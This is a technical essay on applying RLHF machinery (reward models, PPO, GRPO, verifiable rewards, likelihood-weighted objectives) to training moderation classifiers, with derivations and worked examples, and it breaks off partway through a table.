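# Training Classifiers with Reward Models and Policy Optimisation: What Transfers from RLHF and What Breaks

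## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works, and what a classifier needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they would prefer, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on language models that summarise text or follow instructions. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

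A classifier has the narrower job of assigning an input a label from a fixed list. For example, a social platform might use one to sort its users' posts into "violating" (against the platform's rules) and "allowed". The usual way to build such a moderation classifier is to collect posts, have reviewers label them, and train a model to reproduce the labels, which involves no reinforcement learning. Classification also played little part in early RLHF. It accounted for 3.5 per cent of the customer prompts used to develop InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method most later work copied.

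### The three stages

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out that recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with GPT-3, which had only learned to predict the next word of internet text. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This first stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

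In the second stage the contractors stopped writing answers and started ranking them. For each of some 33,000 prompts they put between four and nine of the model's outputs in order, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, r. The link between the numbers and the rankings is the Bradley-Terry formula:

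P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the formula by assuming that every item has a positive strength and that its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e^r gives the expression above. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the reward model scores the preferred output well above the rejected one.

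The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the result. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to shift the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The scores are also a rough guide to what people want. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they had trained on with 72 per cent accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70 per cent.

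The third stage is policy optimisation. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y for each input x. The policy produces an output (a rollout), the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The 31,000 prompts of this stage carried no human labels at all, because the reward model did the judging. The quantity to maximise is

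E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π₀ is a frozen reference model, normally the one from the SFT stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, and is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over outputs drawn from π. The coefficient β sets how heavily this movement is penalised. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from putting all its probability on one output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

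With two labels, the KL divergence is a sum of two terms and is easy to compute by hand. Suppose the reference classifier gives a post a 0.70 chance of being a violation and training raises this to 0.95. The divergence is 0.95 · log(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.30), or about 0.20. If the post is a violation and a correct label earns a reward of 1, the change raises the expected reward by 0.25. The KL penalty subtracts about 0.008 from that gain at β = 0.04, and about 0.20, most of the gain, at β = 1.

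RLHF worked well enough on text to become standard. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

The third stage needs a way to raise the expected reward when the reward arrives only after the model has produced something. Policy gradients do this. The algorithm samples an output, computes the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that output more likely, and takes a step in that direction whose size and sign depend on how good the output was:

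gradient = E[A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

The multiplier A is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. The baseline estimates the average reward the policy would get on that input, so an output gains probability only if its reward is higher than that estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), which includes the reward-modelling chapter, describes the setting as a much-reduced form of reinforcement learning, with one input, one output, one reward and nothing afterwards. In the chapter on algorithms, Lambert adds that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the input reduces the gradient's noise without changing its average. Lambert also notes that the noise is greater when rewards are mostly 0 or 1. Rewards normally take those values when a label is either right or wrong.

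Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that OpenAI used for both summarisation and InstructGPT. It addresses a practical problem: sampling is expensive, so one wants several parameter updates from each batch of rollouts, but repeated updates on the same batch can push the policy much too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, track the ratio ρ between an output's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that produced the batch. They then maximise

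min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip holds ρ between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. If an output had a positive advantage, the algorithm stops raising its probability once ρ passes 1.2. If it had a negative advantage, the lowering stops at 0.8. When an update has moved the probability the wrong way, the clip does not apply and the gradient corrects the error in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the unclipped version averaged −0.39 and the version with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82.

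Clipping constrains a classifier less when it is already confident. A label at probability 0.60 can rise to 0.72 before the gradient vanishes. For a label at 0.90, the limit would be 1.08, which is above 1, so clipping never stops the rise.

PPO gets its baseline from a value function, a further network that learns to predict the reward to come. In language-model training this network is usually about as large as the policy, and it must predict a value at every token (a word or piece of a word) even though the reward arrives only at the end. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, does without it. The policy answers the same question G times, and the group supplies its own baseline:

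A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of answer i receives the same advantage A(i). The rest resembles PPO, including the clipping, except that the KL penalty is applied in the loss instead of the rewards. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question and set β to 0.04.

Suppose a language model judges eight times whether a post breaks the rules, and six of its answers are correct. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If seven answers are correct, the single wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the post. A small constant added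 to the standard deviation prevents division by zero in that case.

Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias by giving extra weight to inputs on which nearly all the answers agree. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division. The objection is that some of those inputs are the hard ones, where one answer in many is right, and reducing their weight may discard the most useful signal.

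### Rewards from a known answer

A reward model is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. In the simplest version, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the output is equivalent to the recorded answer and 0 if it is not. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, RLVR differs from RLHF mainly in where the reward comes from. Practitioners usually pair RLVR with GRPO and RLHF with PPO, but either optimiser works with either reward. Many RLVR training runs for reasoning models now omit the KL penalty.

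For the moderation classifier, the check is trivial. A reviewer has marked the post as violating, and the program compares that mark with the model's label. The reward still depends on the reviewer's judgment, but people don't compare the model's outputs with each other, and there is no reward model. Much of the work on reinforcement learning for classifiers is of this kind. It uses the third stage of RLHF, policy optimisation, but skips the second, training a reward model.

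The DeepSeek team used an in-between arrangement for their mathematics experiments, training a reward model on data that a correctness check had labelled. With this reward model, GRPO raised their model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. The training improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers but did not change the chance that at least one of them was right. The team took this as a sign that the model had become more consistent without gaining new abilities. On a two-label task, random guessing will usually produce the right label within a few tries, so consistency is what matters.

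### What a classifier outputs and how people judge it

Inside a typical classifier, a neural network produces one unbounded score per label, z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1: each label gets e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all labels. With two labels this reduces to

P(violating) = σ(z(violating) − z(allowed))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with labels in place of outputs. A reward model is in effect a two-way classifier that predicts which of two outputs is better.

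The standard training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the true label. The loss is 0.11 for a confident correct prediction (p = 0.9), 0.69 for an even guess (p = 0.5), and 4.6 for a confident mistake (p = 0.01). It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so confident mistakes dominate the training signal.

To act on a classifier's probabilities, a platform must pick a threshold, the score above which it treats a post as violating. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. If 200 of 10,000 posts break the rules, a classifier might flag 250 posts at a threshold of 0.5, 150 of them correctly, for a precision of 60 per cent and a recall of 75 per cent. At 0.8 it might flag 120 posts, 108 of them correctly, which raises precision to 90 per cent but lowers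 recall to 54 per cent. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that allows every post would be right on 98 per cent of them, nearly matching the classifier's 98.5 per cent at the lower threshold.

The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a violation is four times as bad as removing a harmless post, the platform should remove a post whenever 4p exceeds 1 − p, where p is now the chance of a violation. This means removing any post with p above 0.2. The calculation holds only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 20 per cent of the posts it gives a 20 per cent chance are violations. Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful, because a model that gives every post in the example a probability of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two posts apart.

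### Classification as a one-step problem

*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) shows how to restate classification as reinforcement learning. The input is the state, the label is the action, the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for any other, and the episode ends after one step. InstructGPT's training also used one-step episodes, so moving from RLHF to classification requires few changes. The number of possible actions does change, and how much depends on which of two kinds of classifier is used.

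A direct classifier outputs a probability for every label in a single pass. A reasoning classifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning about the post and then names a label. It might quote the relevant rule and consider whether the post is satire.

| | RLHF on a text model | Direct classifier | Reasoning classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | a prompt | a post | a post, with instructions |
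| Action | a whole response | one label | reasoning and then a label |
| Possible actions | practically unlimited | two | practically unlimited texts ending in one of two labels |
| Reward | score from a reward model | usually 1 or 0 | usually 1 or 0, for the final label |
| Expected reward | estimated from rollouts | exact, by adding up over the labels | estimated from rollouts |
| Reference model | the SFT model | the classifier before reinforcement learning | the language model before reinforcement learning |

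For the direct classifier, the expected reward on a labelled post is p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p, the probability of the true label, so it can be computed without sampling. Jaeger and Geiger point out that replacing p with log p gives back cross-entropy. On a single post, p and log p are both highest at p = 1, but their gradients differ when p is below 1.

The trainer cannot compute the reasoning classifier's probability of answering "violating" exactly, because it is a sum over every piece of reasoning that could lead to that word, and there are far too many to list. The trainer can only estimate it by sampling many answers and counting how many are "violating". Policy gradients are designed for this situation, where the trainer has a reward for a long sampled text but cannot backpropagate from that reward to the parameters.

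The KL penalty also has a different effect in classification. In RLHF, it partly serves to keep the policy from producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly. A direct classifier with two labels can't produce such text, so the penalty mostly keeps its probabilities away from 0 and 1. A classifier that writes out its reasoning can still produce strange text.

Reinforcement learning requires an objective that can be computed separately for each input. Jaeger and Geiger point out that mean average precision, a common measure in object detection, doesn't meet this requirement because it is defined only for a whole dataset. The same is true of precision and recall. The usual workaround is a per-item reward that closely tracks the measure.

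### What the trainer knows about the right answer

How much any of this can help depends heavily on the feedback available, and the moderation example can take three forms.

If a reviewer has read the post and recorded the true label, the trainer knows the reward for both labels, including the one the model did not choose, and can use cross-entropy directly. There is no obvious need for a reward model on such posts.

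Sometimes the trainer learns only whether the chosen label was right. For example, when a platform removes a post and the author appeals, a reviewer upholds or reverses the removal. With two labels, a reversal reveals the correct one. If the classifier chooses among six rule categories, learning that its choice was wrong still leaves five candidates. Supervised learning then has no target to imitate, but a policy gradient needs only the reward for the chosen label. The feedback is also lopsided, because nobody appeals when the system lets a violation through.

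In other cases the trainer has only comparisons. Reviewers who disagree about what counts as a violation may still agree that one post is worse than another, or that one written explanation of a decision is better than another. The Bradley-Terry formula fits both kinds of comparison, but comparing posts yields scores without a fixed zero. These scores rank posts by severity without identifying where violations begin, so the platform must get its threshold from another source.

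### Why anyone would try it

Jaeger and Geiger observe that researchers have long known how to rewrite any supervised problem as reinforcement learning but have rarely done so. The benefit was unclear, and reinforcement learning had a reputation for being harder. People who try it on classifiers anyway tend to be trying to solve one of a few problems.

Teams may have too few labels. InstructGPT's third stage used prompts that no contractor had labelled, and a platform with a few thousand reviewed posts and millions of unreviewed ones would like to do the same. The labels they have may also be unreliable. Cross-entropy loss is very high when a model confidently disagrees with the recorded label, even if that label is wrong, while a reward of 1 or 0 limits the penalty from any one bad label. Reward signals also contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20 per cent of the annotations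 in one carefully prepared set of step-by-step mathematics judgments are incorrect.

Another reason to train a classifier with rewards is that some errors are worse than others. A reward can be any number, so a trainer can subtract four points for a missed violation and one for a wrongful removal, then use the optimiser to balance the two kinds of error.

The remaining motive applies only to reasoning classifiers. Platforms have many labelled posts, but very few come with a written account of how a careful reviewer reached the decision. Supervised fine-tuning would need those accounts as examples, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the labels, because the model writes its own reasoning and is rewarded for any reasoning that leads to the right answer.

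## Theory: what a policy gradient does when the output is a label

On a labelled post, a direct classifier's expected reward is p, the probability it assigns to the true label. This removes most of the reasons for training such a model with a policy gradient, and it is also why that training is slowest on the posts the model gets most badly wrong.

### The gradient without sampling

With K labels the expected reward is still p, because every wrong label earns 0. Differentiating the softmax with respect to the labels' scores z gives

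∂p/∂z(true) = p(1 − p)

∂p/∂z(other) = −p · π(other)

One forward pass produces every number in these formulas, so the trainer can backpropagate from them as from any other loss.

A policy-gradient algorithm that samples labels estimates the same gradient less accurately. A rollout is correct with probability p. Without a baseline, a correct rollout contributes 1 − p to the estimate for the true label's score, and a wrong one contributes nothing. The average contribution is therefore p(1 − p), which equals the exact gradient, but the standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p) times that average. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation for one rollout equals the average. At p = 0.001, it is about 32 times the average, and about 100,000 rollouts must be averaged to reduce it to a tenth of the exact gradient.

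Subtracting a baseline from the reward can reduce noise in the gradient. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) uses a baseline that needs no label, the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the expected reward if the true labels followed the classifier's own probabilities. If a classifier spreads its probability evenly over ten digits, the baseline is 0.1, so a correct guess has an advantage of 0.9 and a wrong one −0.1. With two labels, a baseline of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label, removes the noise entirely because correct and wrong rollouts both contribute p(1 − p). But computing that baseline before sampling requires the true label, and a trainer that has the label doesn't need to sample.

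The exact gradient requires the reward for every label, which logs of past decisions, such as the outcomes of appeals, rarely contain. *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making* (Chen, Gummadi and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual remedy, inverse propensity scoring. The trainer divides the observed reward by the probability with which the old system chose that label, and enters zero for every other label. A reward of 1 for a label that the old system chose 5 per cent of the time counts as 20. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy. The poster for the same work calls the method "a pretty lame inference principle" and recommends filling in the missing rewards with a model's predictions.

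### What is left of PPO

With a single step, PPO's value function only has to predict the expected reward on the current input, which is again p. A separate value network would learn to predict the probability that the classifier labels each post correctly, which the trainer can read from the softmax if the post has a label.

In a game, the value of a move depends on how the player will continue, so the value function must be relearned as the policy changes. Chen and colleagues note that in a one-step problem like classification, where nothing follows the label, action values are the same under every policy. They use a single network as both the policy and the reward predictor. Jaeger and Geiger show that value learning in this setting amounts to fitting each label's score to 1 or 0 by least squares. Discount factors and other methods of spreading credit over time are unnecessary because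 a single decision earns the whole reward.

Clipping still limits the size of an update, and the limit is tightest where the classifier is most wrong. With ε = 0.2, a true label's probability can rise from 0.001 to 0.0012 before its gradient becomes zero. At that rate, it needs at least 35 batches of rollouts to reach 0.5, unless updates on other posts also raise it.

The KL penalty also carries over from RLHF. The best policy under the penalised objective gives each label a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r/β). With two labels, and a reward that is 1 higher for the true label, this multiplies the odds of the true label by e^(1/β). If the reference classifier π₀ gives a post's true label a probability of 0.70, the best policy gives it 0.86 when β = 1 and almost exactly 1 when β = 0.04.

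A hard limit on the KL divergence behaves differently from a penalty. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Hao and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on a choice between two options with noisy rewards, which is close to a two-label task with unreliable labels. With the hard limit, whenever a batch happened to favour the worse option, the policy moved towards that option as far as the limit allowed, however long training had run. With the penalty, the errors averaged out and the policy settled on the better option.

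### How strongly each objective moves the true label

Cross-entropy training raises log p instead of p. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the true label's score moves at a rate of 1 − p rather than p(1 − p). GRPO instead divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for 0-or-1 rewards in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the score moves at a rate of about √(p(1 − p)).

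| True-label probability p | Cross-entropy: 1 − p | GRPO, large groups: √(p(1 − p)) | Expected reward: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0995 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0995 | 0.0099 |

The cross-entropy gradient is about a thousand times as large as the expected-reward gradient when the classifier is confidently wrong, but the two are nearly equal when it is confidently right.

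Integrating these rates gives training times. Suppose an image has 1,000 possible labels, the classifier starts with equal probabilities, and its scores for that image can move freely. Cross-entropy raises the true label's probability to 0.5 in about 8 units of time, GRPO in 63 and expected reward in about 1,010. Going from 0.5 to 0.99 takes 102 units with cross-entropy, 20 with GRPO and 108 with expected reward. A two-label classifier that starts near 0.5 therefore loses little by training on expected reward, except on posts it has come to misjudge confidently. With many labels, the early phase dominates, and its length grows roughly with K for expected reward, √K for GRPO and log K for cross-entropy.

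The results above assume exact gradients. With 1,000 classes and a policy that starts out uniform, a group of 16 rollouts contains the right label only about 1.6 per cent of the time. In the remaining groups every reward is 0, so GRPO learns nothing from the image. The large-group formula therefore overstates the update. At p = 0.001 with 16 rollouts, GRPO moves the true label's score by about 0.004 on average, compared with 0.032 in the table.

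*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, for any single image, a plain policy gradient, or GRPO with one rollout per input, on average updates the model in the same direction as cross-entropy. Both raise the true label relative to the rest, and the updates differ only in scale. If the model starts with equal probability on every label, the difference in scale is the same for every image, so multiplying the learning rate by K would make the expected-reward update match the cross-entropy update exactly.

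The policy gradient stops matching the cross-entropy gradient as soon as some images become easier than others. In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband (2026) shows that cross-entropy weights all images in a batch equally, while the policy gradient weights each image by the probability the model currently assigns to its correct label. An image at 0.9 therefore gets 90 times the weight of one at 0.01, and no single learning rate can correct this. More rollouts can't either, because the weighting is part of the exact gradient.

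### Weight functions and the route back to likelihood

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, put these comparisons into one formula. For any of the objectives, the gradient is the average over inputs of

w(p) · ∇p

and the objectives differ only in the weight w. Expected reward has w = 1, GRPO has 1/√(p(1 − p)), and likelihood, which for a classifier is the same objective as cross-entropy, has 1/p. Their own method, MaxRL, starts from the series for the logarithm:

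log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that k independent rollouts all miss. The chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which the literature calls pass@k. Differentiating the series therefore gives

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Expected reward is pass@1, so training on it keeps the first term and drops the rest. The dropped terms matter most when p is small, because even many attempts may all fail. Stopping after T terms gives a weight of (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p, which is 1 at T = 1 and approaches 1/p as T grows.

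| p | Expected reward | GRPO, large groups | MaxRL, T = 16 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 31.6 | 15.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The trainer can get these weights by changing one line of code. The standard estimator sums the gradients of the successful rollouts and divides by the total number of rollouts, N, while MaxRL divides by the number of successes. Given at least one success, the average gradient over successful rollouts has expected value ∇ log p. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and multiplying the two gives the MaxRL gradient with T = N. Extra rollouts reduce noise in both methods, but they leave the standard estimator's objective unchanged and bring MaxRL's closer to likelihood.

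For a direct classifier, all successful rollouts on an image are the same label, so they have the same gradient, and their average is exactly the cross-entropy gradient. MaxRL then amounts to cross-entropy training that skips every image for which no rollout produced the correct label. If the classifier starts with equal probabilities over 1,000 classes and there are 16 rollouts per image, MaxRL would initially skip 98.4 per cent of images. With enough rollouts it should behave like cross-entropy, and it did in Tajwar and colleagues' ImageNet test. But a trainer who has the labels can get the same gradient from one forward pass.

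Tajwar and colleagues recommend also subtracting the group's mean reward before dividing by that mean. If six of eight rollouts judge a post correctly, MaxRL then gives each correct one an advantage of +0.33 and each wrong one −1, while GRPO gives them +0.58 and −1.73. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets +7 under MaxRL and +2.65 under GRPO. A group with no correct rollouts contributes nothing, which lowers T to N − 1.

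GRPO's weight, unlike likelihood's, rises again as p approaches 1, so posts at p = 0.99 get as much weight as posts at p = 0.01. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this rise helps explain why GRPO-trained models lose variety in their answers when the training set contains many easy problems. Their derivation covers only rewards of 0 or 1. A platform that penalises missed violations more than wrongful removals would need a different derivation, or would have to weight the posts to reflect the difference.

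### Plateaus and local maxima

The factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label, brings the gradient close to zero at both ends of the scale. This is harmless near p = 1, where the reward is already close to its best value. Near p = 0 it creates a plateau, where the gradient is close to zero even though the classifier is confidently wrong and the reward is far from its best value.

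Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, prove a lower bound on how long the harmful plateau lasts. They assume a reward of 1 for one option and 0 for the rest, as in classification, with a uniform starting policy and step sizes of at most 1. Gradient ascent then stays at least 0.9 below the best reward for a number of steps proportional to the number of options. The bound is loose. For 1,000 labels, it guarantees only about 20 steps, whereas the calculation behind the training times above gives about 1,000.

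Local maxima would be a more serious problem, because longer training does not fix them. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of local maxima in expected reward can grow exponentially with the number of labels and features, even with a single input, fixed rewards and a linear model. Lazić and colleagues restate the theorem, as do Aouali and Sakhi. However, this is a worst-case result, and the single-input version does not apply to ordinary classification, where only the correct label is rewarded. In a linear softmax model, the log of the correct label's probability p is a concave function of the weights, so any local maximum is also a global one. Since p increases with log p, the same is true of p. The bad cases for a single input must therefore involve rewards for more than one label.

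With several inputs, expected reward can have local maxima that are not global, even when rewards are just 0 or 1. Suppose a moderation classifier has one feature x and one weight w, and gives a post a σ(wx) chance of being a violation. Three posts with x = 1 are violations and two posts with x = 2 are allowed. A large positive w gets three of the five right, which is the best this model can do. But if training starts at w = 0, gradient ascent on expected reward makes w negative and stops at a local maximum near w = −0.65, where the classifier gets only two right. Training with cross-entropy also gets two right, with a single optimum near w = −0.18. Its objective is concave, so gradient ascent can reach that optimum, but concavity does not guarantee that the optimum has the highest accuracy.

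Partial credit creates another kind of trap, and a team that adds it to help a classifier learn may slow the learning down. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies a choice among three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. On a platform, these might be the right rule, a closely related rule and an unrelated one. Under a policy gradient, each option's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. If the starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 respectively, the average reward is only about 0.15, so the near miss is far above average. Its score initially rises more than four times as fast as the best option's, because it has five times the probability. The policy drifts towards the near miss and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape. With 0-or-1 rewards this can't happen when the scores can move freely, because every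 wrong label is below average and its score falls while the true label's rises.

Mei and Osband's remedy shrinks the contribution of options that are both unlikely and worse than average. They prove that this removes the trap when each input has its own parameters, but they also give a counterexample for parameters shared across inputs, which all neural networks have.

Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that plateaus are a bigger problem for real image classifiers than poor local maxima. Training on expected reward gave the highest training error of any objective they tried on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Training on log-likelihood even produced higher expected reward on the training data than training on expected reward itself. On CIFAR-10 the test errors were 19.9 per cent for expected reward and 10.4 per cent for log-likelihood. In a much longer run,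 every objective except squared error reached about 6.5 per cent, which a classifier stuck at a poor local maximum would not have done.

Chen and colleagues' proposed fix starts with a KL-style penalty that favours spread-out probabilities. Maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the policy to a target distribution proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. This objective still has plateaus, so they swap the two distributions in the divergence, which turns it into cross-entropy against soft labels, and add a squared-error term. The new objective is convex in the scores, and bringing it close to its minimum guarantees that the penalised reward is close to its maximum. Lazić and colleagues find that a KL penalty alone only partly improves the optimisation landscape.

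The problem grows with the number of options. Aouali and Sakhi trained recommenders on logged data with 60,000, 200,000 and 1,000,000 items to choose from. Methods that maximised an estimate of expected reward could collapse after small changes to the batch size or learning-rate schedule. Methods that maximised a reward-weighted log-likelihood were stable and earned more reward on all three datasets, even though their objectives estimate the reward very poorly. The weighted log-likelihood is concave in a linear softmax model, and therefore also in a moderation classifier that trains only a final layer on top of a frozen language model. It is not concave when the whole network is trained, although the gradients keep the same form as cross-entropy's.

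### Why a weak gradient can help with wrong labels

Expected-reward training minimises 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the true label. This is half the absolute error, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for the true label and 0 for every other label. The true label contributes 1 − p to that sum, and the other labels contribute their total probability, which is also 1 − p.

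Absolute error has an advantage when reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer records the wrong label with probability η, and each wrong label is equally likely. For any prediction, the values of 1 − π(k) over all K labels add up to K − 1. Using this constant, the expected loss on the recorded label works out as

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · (1 − p) + η

where p is still the probability of the label that is really true. The noise rescales the loss and adds a constant, but the minimum stays where it was as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, or one half for two labels. Ghosh and colleagues gave the general condition in 2017: a loss resists this kind of noise if its sum over all possible labels is constant.

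Cross-entropy fails that condition. With two labels and 20 per cent of them flipped, its expected gradient on the true label's score is 0.8 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the true label, so training raises p to 0.8 and stops there. The gradient of expected reward is 0.6 · p(1 − p), which is weaker at first but keeps raising p towards 1. A classifier at 0.8 still picks the right label, so in this idealised case both objectives lead to the same decisions. The probabilities are very different, however, and that matters for setting thresholds. The practical risk for cross-entropy comes from how it treats individual posts.

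If a reviewer mistakenly marks a harmless post as violating, and the classifier gives "violating" a probability of 0.001, cross-entropy moves the score by 0.999, twice as much as for a correctly labelled post whose label has probability 0.5. Under expected reward, the correctly labelled post has 250 times the influence of the mislabelled one. A large network can eventually memorise the mistake, and cross-entropy pushes it much harder towards doing so than expected reward does.

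This is another effect of the plateau. The gradient formulas depend only on p, which can be low because a post is hard or because its label is wrong. So dividing by p helps if most low-probability posts are hard, and hurts if most are mislabelled. The noise result also holds only when mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong labels. If reviewers nearly always mistake a certain kind of satire for abuse, η is above one half for those posts, and maximising expected reward will train the classifier to repeat the error.

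Generalised cross-entropy (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) is one compromise between cross-entropy and expected reward that needs no sampling. It minimises (1 − p^q)/q for some q between 0 and 1. It moves the true label's score at a rate of p^q · (1 − p), which becomes the cross-entropy rate as q approaches 0 and the expected-reward rate at q = 1. At q = 0.5 and small p, the rate is almost the same as GRPO's with large groups, so a team that likes how GRPO treats hard examples can get nearly the same effect from an ordinary loss.

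*Tighter Bounds Lead to Improved Classifiers* (Le Roux, 2017) instead maximises a lower bound on p, the probability of the correct label. For any reference value q, p is at least q · (1 + log(p/q)). If q is the classifier's value of p from earlier in training, raising this bound is cross-entropy training with each example weighted by q. Training starts as plain cross-entropy, with all q equal, and shifts towards expected reward as the values of q are updated. This order suits the training times above because cross-entropy gets the classifier off the plateau, and the weights then reduce the influence of examples whose correct labels it still gives low probability.

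### When reasoning comes before the label

The case against sampling doesn't apply to a classifier that writes out its reasoning before the label. The probability of the true label, p, is then a sum over every text that ends in that label, which a single forward pass can't compute. The trainer could have the model answer immediately and apply cross-entropy to the label, but that would optimise p for a model that doesn't reason.

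A reasoning classifier's rollouts also carry information that the label does not. Two correct rollouts may reach "violating" by different arguments, each with its own gradient, whereas correct rollouts from a direct classifier are identical. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the likelihood gradient is the average of those gradients over the model's own successful rollouts. The equivalent of cross-entropy for a reasoning classifier is therefore to imitate its own correct rollouts in the proportions in which it produces them.

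The weight functions carry over unchanged because they depend only on p, but the range of p that matters is different. On a two-label task, a model that guesses is right about half the time, and at p = 0.5 GRPO and likelihood have the same weight. Their weights diverge on posts that the model consistently mislabels. If it labels a satirical post as literal 98 times in 100, a group of 16 rollouts contains a correct answer only about 28 per cent of the time. When it does, the model can learn from that answer, and the objective determines how much weight the answer gets.

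When there are few possible labels, the reward is also a weaker signal of whether the reasoning was sound. Suppose that 40 per cent of rollouts apply the rule properly and always reach the right label, while the other 60 per cent guess and are right half the time. The average reward is 0.7, and 43 per cent of the correct answers are lucky guesses, each of which training will make more likely. On average, training still favours proper reasoning, which has an advantage of +0.3 against −0.2 for guessing. With 1,000 possible labels, that gap of 0.5 would be almost 1, because a guess would almost never be right.

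## Theory: what a reward model and preference pairs add when there are few labels

When the possible outputs are a short list of labels, the reward model in RLHF is already a classifier. It gives each label y a score r(x, y) for post x and predicts the label with the highest score. Policy optimisation can reduce the compute needed for this prediction, or blend it with the prediction of an earlier classifier, but it can't add information to the reward model.

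### The optimum is a formula

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from rewriting the objective for an arbitrary policy π:

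E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

For a text model, Z is a sum over every possible response, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. For a classifier with K labels, the sum has K terms. Suppose a reference classifier gives a post a probability of 0.6 for spam, 0.3 for harassment and 0.1 for threat. The reward model scores the same labels 0, 1 and 0.5, and β is 0.5.

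| | Spam | Harassment | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
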